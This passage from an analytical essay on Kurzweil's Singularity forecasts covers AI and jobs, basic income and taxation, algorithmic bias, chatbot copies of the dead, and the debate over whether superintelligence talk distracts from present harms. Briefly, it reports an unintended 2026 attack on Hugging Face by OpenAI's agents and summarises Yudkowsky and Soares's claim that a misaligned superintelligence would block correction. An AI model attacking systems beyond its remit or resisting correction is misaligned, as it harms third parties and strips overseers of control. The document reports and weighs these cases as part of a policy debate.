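These results are compatible. If 8% of workers are aged 22 to 25 and a fifth of those are in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall in that group is only about 0.3% of all employment, too little to show up in an average across all ages. The Danish data also end before AI agents became widely useful, and they follow people who already had jobs, whereas the American losses are among people trying to get their first job.

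AI may not explain the whole American gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Comparing workers within the same firm removes much, but not all, of the effect of these changes, because a software company short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring receptionists. The decline among young workers is a serious warning, but it is not yet evidence that most jobs are disappearing.

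### Basic income and who would pay for it

Researchers have tested cash payments, but never in an economy where machines had taken most of the jobs. In the largest American trial of its kind, funded in part by Sam Altman, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients of the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and had about $1,500 a year less income from other sources. They were still much better off because the payments came to $12,000 a year.

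Critics of basic income see the fall in hours worked as its main drawback, because the country loses that work. The objection is weaker if machines can do the work instead. The trial provides little evidence about the situation Kurzweil has in mind, since its participants could still find jobs and other taxpayers could easily support 1,000 people.

A national scheme paying $1,000 a month to some 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output and more than half of federal revenue. Most of that revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which are paid largely out of wages. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that American taxes take 25 to 33% of income from labour, but only about 5% of income from equipment and software.

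Suppose wages fall from 60% to 30% of a $30 trillion economy. About $9 trillion a year is then taxed at 5% instead of around 28%, and the government loses about $2 trillion just when it needs an extra $3.2 trillion. If output doubles in the meantime, wages stay at $18 trillion, so wage taxes bring in as much as before, and a 5% tax on the extra capital income adds $1.5 trillion. Kurzweil's optimism about basic income therefore depends on either very fast growth or a different tax system. He doesn't discuss the worst case, in which AI takes over many jobs without making the economy grow much faster.

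Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose changing taxes in two stages in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. As wages shrink, governments would first tax consumption more heavily, since people would still consume most of what the economy produced. Later, if most output went into building more machines, a tax on human consumption would not cover that output, and governments would have to tax capital directly. Capital is harder to tax than a payroll because owners can move it abroad. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

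### Would job losses stop the investment?

In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), Ford argues that job losses from automation would be an obstacle to the Singularity. Automating most routine jobs takes less advanced technology than the Singularity does, so it should happen first. People who lost those jobs would cut their spending. Companies would then sell less, have no reason to invest in better machines, and stop paying for the research that would have led to the Singularity.

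The argument is weak where it infers lost demand from lost wages. When a company replaces workers with machines, the money it saves goes to its owners, suppliers or customers, and some of them will spend it. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers, who spend 95% of it, and 40 to owners, who spend half. Together they consume 77. If wages fall to 30 and owners get 70, consumption drops to 63.5. The economy avoids a slump if investment rises from 23 to 36.5 to fill the gap, and a boom in data centres would contribute to that rise.

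Companies will not keep building data centres forever without customers, as Ford could reply, but those customers need not be ordinary workers. Moody's Analytics estimated that the top 10% of American earners accounted for nearly half of all consumer spending in 2025. Governments and armed forces also buy AI. An economy that mainly served rich people and governments would be grim for everyone else, but it could still fund research.

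Governments can also replace lost wages quickly. American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020, yet total personal income rose by about 10% that month because Congress sent cheques and raised unemployment benefits. Spending on goods was soon higher than before the pandemic. Cash can also raise output when an economy has spare capacity. In rural Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households and estimated that each dollar paid out raised local output by about $2.50, with hardly any inflation.

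These examples show that politicians can interrupt the chain of events Ford describes, but not that they will. The American payments of 2020 were temporary, and the government borrowed to make them. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt, inflation and borrowing costs now leave governments much less room to respond to a shock. Ford recommends a guaranteed income, so his argument is best read as a prediction of what happens if governments do nothing.

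Ford also assumed that machines would take over routine work well before they could do advanced research. But by 2026 they were writing most of the code at a leading laboratory and solving research-level mathematics problems, while most office jobs remained. If companies automate AI research in 2027 or 2028, as Kokotajlo expects, mass unemployment will not have had time to reduce their funding. Ford's argument applies better to Kurzweil's schedule, in which human-level machines compete for jobs from 2029, sixteen years before the Singularity, and falling wages could reduce demand in the meantime.

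## Ethical problems and the claim that superintelligence distracts from them

AI can cause several harms without becoming superintelligent, including lost wages. Critics say that Singularity forecasters also neglect discrimination, privacy, unequal access to enhancement and the concentration of power. Some also argue that focusing on superintelligence draws attention away from these problems.

### Problems that need no superintelligence

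Many American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the ratings of one such program, COMPAS, with the later criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so the score meant the same thing for both.

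Both sides can be right. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 250 in group B reoffend. In each group the program flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who don't reoffend. In group B it flags 250 people, 100 of them wrongly, which is 13% of those who don't reoffend. If groups reoffend at different rates, a program that makes mistakes can't equalize all three measures: the share of reoffenders it flags, the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and faster computers don't help with that decision.

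AI also raises privacy problems because it makes personal data easier to collect and analyse. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI systems often reveal facts about people that they want to keep private or don't know themselves. Kurzweil promotes using the personal data of someone who cannot consent. He kept the papers of his father, Fredric, who died in 1970, and with his daughter Amy used them to create a chatbot that answers questions in Fredric's own words. He hopes that later versions will look and behave like his father.

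Nobody could have asked Fredric about this, because the technology did not exist in his lifetime. Old letters also contain other people's secrets, and the European Union's data protection law doesn't cover the dead. It is easy to sympathize with a son who misses his father, but a company that charges a widow every month to talk to a copy of her husband has a reason to make it hard for her to stop. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge warned in 2024 that companies could use such copies to advertise to grieving relatives. They proposed asking for consent from both the person being copied and the people who will talk to the copy.

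Kurzweil again relies on falling prices to answer concerns about access to enhancement. One of his examples is AIDS drugs, which did become much cheaper. Combination treatment cost more than $10,000 a year in rich countries when an Indian manufacturer offered it for $350 in 2001. But the lower price did not ensure access in South Africa, where the president doubted that HIV causes AIDS and the government was slow to provide the drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that this delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

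Getting an enhancement late puts people at a competitive disadvantage, a problem that medicine mostly lacks. A patient who gets a drug late still recovers if they live long enough to take it, but a worker who gets a better memory five years late has spent those years competing with people who already had one. Kurzweil expected the delay between early and late adopters to shrink from about ten years to a couple of years by the mid-2020s. Chatbots fit this prediction, since OpenAI offered ChatGPT free from the day it was released, but brain implants that require surgery may not spread so easily.

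OpenAI also provides the best-documented case of a struggle for control of an AI company. Its founders gave a non-profit board the right to dismiss the chief executive, so that investors would not control a dangerous technology. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Whether or not their reasons were good, the directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but too little power to keep him out against the staff and the main investor.

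### What Kurzweil wrote about danger

Kurzweil has written about catastrophic risks. *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including engineered viruses and tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. In October 2005, he and the computer scientist Bill Joy protested in the New York Times against the US government's publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome. He opposed giving up whole fields of research because he thought this would drive the work underground, but he was willing to ban particular technologies, such as nanorobots that can reproduce in the wild.

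He wrote only briefly about superintelligence itself, but admitted that no purely technical defence would be reliable, because a more intelligent machine could get around anything less intelligent people designed. He proposed developing AI in small steps in an open market, in the hope that it would take on human values along the way.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* also has a chapter on peril. In it, Kurzweil distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and describes research on both. He ends cautiously optimistic and hopes many people will share the powers of AI. A year before the book came out, he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought its wording was too vague and said companies that paused would fall behind those that didn't.

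The charge of neglect is fairer for more ordinary problems. Kurzweil answered the worry about unequal access at some length in 2005, though mostly by pointing to falling prices. He hopes that many people will share AI's powers but offers no plan for bringing that about. He treats copies of the dead mainly as a puzzle about identity, and he devotes far less space in his books to biased software than to runaway nanorobots.

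### Critics who fear catastrophe more than he does

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought Kurzweil took even the spectacular dangers too lightly. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in April 2000, Joy described reading part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication and feeling sure that it understated the chance of a bad outcome. He worried most about self-replication, because a virus or nanorobot that copies itself could do unlimited damage, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Someone might also need only knowledge to make such a virus or nanorobot, not rare materials or a large factory. Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

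Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. Taken literally, this allows for an almost 50% chance of disaster, so the two men disagreed less about the odds than about what to do. Twenty-six years later, nobody has built a self-replicating nanorobot, but engineered viruses are still a serious concern.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects Kurzweil's hope that AI will take on human values. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, and that good behaviour in training does not show what the system would do once nobody could stop it. They add that developers would have to get the goals right on the first attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from correcting them. If they are right, Kurzweil's open market would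 not protect people, since customers see only how a system behaves while people still control it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI says it did not intend, supports part of this argument. It is evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but not that such behaviour ends in extinction, since OpenAI was able to act once it found out.

### Critics who think the subject a distraction

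Joy and Yudkowsky wanted people to worry more about machines that surpass us. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) argued that alarm about the Singularity distracted people from the real danger, which he described as "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step in handing over control makes sense by itself, from the pocket calculator to satellite navigation to medical diagnosis. Once a program diagnoses better than doctors do, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett warned that people credit machines with more understanding than they have, and that they lose the skills they no longer practise.

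In a 2025 Polish study, doctors found growths in 28.4% of bowel examinations before they began using AI to help detect them, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop, but the result fits Dennett's warning about the loss of skills.

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the story people tell about AI more than to the technology. His main example was automatic translation. Companies copied millions of human translations and had to keep collecting new ones because language and news change every day. The translators were not paid, and most did not know their work was being used. Lanier argued that if a company presents the result as an independent artificial mind, its customers forget the people whose work it depends on. He compared this to a religion in which labourers build pyramids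 for a god while the benefits go to the priests.

Lanier rejected the argument that free services repay translators, saying that people can't live on informal benefits. Authors have since had some success in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement does not establish the general right to payment that Lanier wanted.

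Writing in Nature for researchers and their funders, Crawford and Calo (2016) complained that hypothetical cases dominated public debate while hospitals and courts already used AI without an agreed method for assessing its lasting effects on people. One of their examples was a program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. Researchers could find this error only by studying the hospital's practices as well as the program.

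In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) called belief in the Singularity "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich societies at a time when 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water. He compared the possibility of superintelligence to Bertrand Russell's teapot orbiting the sun, which nobody can disprove but nobody has reason to believe in.

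Floridi's evidence is now outdated. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, an earlier version of the essay, used Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught in 2016 to praise Hitler, to illustrate the state of AI at the time. In 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he used Tay again to illustrate the state of AI then and for the foreseeable future.

The editors of Nature made a similar argument in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. They suspected that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three other critics had made a related complaint that March in a statement for her research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations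 in the letter that Kurzweil would not sign, but said that its warnings about powerful digital minds overshadowed those recommendations.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced these ideas to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the drive to build human-level AI has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label explains anything. It groups Kurzweil, who expects a wonderful future from AI, with Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop its development. The history of an idea also can't show whether a forecast is accurate, though it may help explain why the forecast attracts money.

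### The argument step by step

These critics don't all say the same thing, but their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already harms people, for example through discrimination, surveillance and unpaid use of their work. (Empirical)
2. Talk of superintelligence takes attention, money or legislators' time that would otherwise go to those harms. (Empirical)
3. Superintelligence is so unlikely or so distant that attention to it does less good. (Mainly empirical, since it depends on a forecast)
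4. People ought to direct their attention to where it does the most good. (Moral)

It follows that people should talk about superintelligence less.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI already harms people. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether attention to superintelligence reduces attention to present harms, and on how likely superintelligence is. Dennett's and Lanier's criticisms depend less on attention being scarce. They think the usual story about AI gives people a false picture of it, which can mislead even those who have time to consider every kind of risk.

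### Testing the claim about attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

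Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, which should be negative if the distraction claim were true.

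| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually use a threshold of 0.05 and look for a value below it. Six of the seven changes are positive. The exception, a fall in the perceived impact of present harms, only just misses the threshold. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, but everyone in that study was American and half the participants in the second were British,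 so an effect confined to Britain is still possible.

The third study was large enough for its statistically non-significant results to be informative. Its unadjusted P-values imply that the headlines are unlikely to have lowered the ratings of likelihood or impact by more than about 0.2 points out of ten.

One forum writer concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiment's five headlines are very little compared with years of news coverage, and participants in 2024 had already heard plenty about AI doom. Unlike the experiment, an editor who prints a story about extinction has to leave out another story, perhaps one about biased hiring software,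 and readers who never hear about that software can't worry about it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and poor mental health. In their view, warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Campaigners who fear superintelligence may therefore win more support by talking about the harms that Gebru and Floridi want them to discuss.

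### Budgets, laws and research

A survey experiment can't show what happens to budgets, laws or research. The evidence on those is patchy and points in both directions.

The critics' best example is the British government, which set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, when the risk of human extinction from AI was much in the news. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on severe risks, and not on freedom of speech or bias, which is one of the harms the critics list. But the severe risks it named were mostly crime, cyber-attacks and weapons, so concern about national security displaced work on bias more clearly than concern about superintelligence did.

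In November 2023, within days of Britain's summit on the dangers of advanced AI, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including protecting rights and workers. The pledge seems to count against the claim that superintelligence distracts from such problems, but the effect of the talk of extinction is unclear. The foundations might have given more without it, or the publicity might have encouraged them to give.

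European law also fits the displacement claim poorly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with rules for software that affects people's jobs and credit. In 2023, amid warnings that AI could cause human extinction, legislators kept those rules and added duties for the most capable models. The EU later postponed the rules on jobs and credit, but mainly to give companies time to comply and standards bodies time to finish their work.

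Largely separate groups of researchers study superintelligence and AI's ethical problems. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety field or the ethics field. Few researchers therefore seem to move between the fields, but the fields may still compete for the same grants and students. Testing this would require finding out what funders and legislators dropped when they took up superintelligence.

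### How likely does a disaster have to be?

Even if attention is scarce, superintelligence might deserve a large share of it. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to an average of 800 deaths. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a far higher estimate, a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

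A familiar objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are not tiny, and that leading scientists in the field take them seriously. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who, like Nature's editors, want to set the risk aside. Floridi would answer that a number is not evidence just because an expert gives it, and experts' poor record of forecasting AI gives him some support. But their recent errors have mostly come from expecting too little of AI, which makes the risk harder to dismiss.

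Price's principle is a reason to take a risk seriously, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it. The right amount also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. Spending a million pounds on auditing hiring software may do more good than spending it on a danger that nobody yet knows how to reduce. Price recommends that the same community work on both present harms and the risks of superintelligence.

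The two kinds of risk are also less separate than the argument assumes. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how smaller harms, such as manipulation and the erosion of trust, could accumulate until a society can no longer withstand a shock. The attack on Hugging Face belongs in both categories, because it harmed a company in 2026 and happened when a developer lost control of its agents. Floridi's own distinction between acting successfully and being intelligent leads to the same conclusion, since agents don't have to be intelligent in his sense to break into a computer.

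### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei used talk of superintelligence to argue for limits, which a company leader would have little reason to do if such talk mainly helped companies avoid regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published the same year, also called for restraint.

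These cases count against the Nature editors' claim that fear of powerful AI weakens the argument for regulation, but they don't remove the suspicion about motives. Of Amodei's three proposals, the evaluators would burden companies least, because they can watch a company without slowing it down. In February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors.

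Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 suggests that the same belief can lead a company both to race and to ask for limits in the same year. The belief may not have been the only cause of the September calls for limits, since they came two months after the attack on Hugging Face showed that the danger was real.

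None of Amodei's three proposals deals directly with discrimination, consent or access to enhancement. A slower pace would still help with all three problems, because courts, regulators and researchers would have more time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it.
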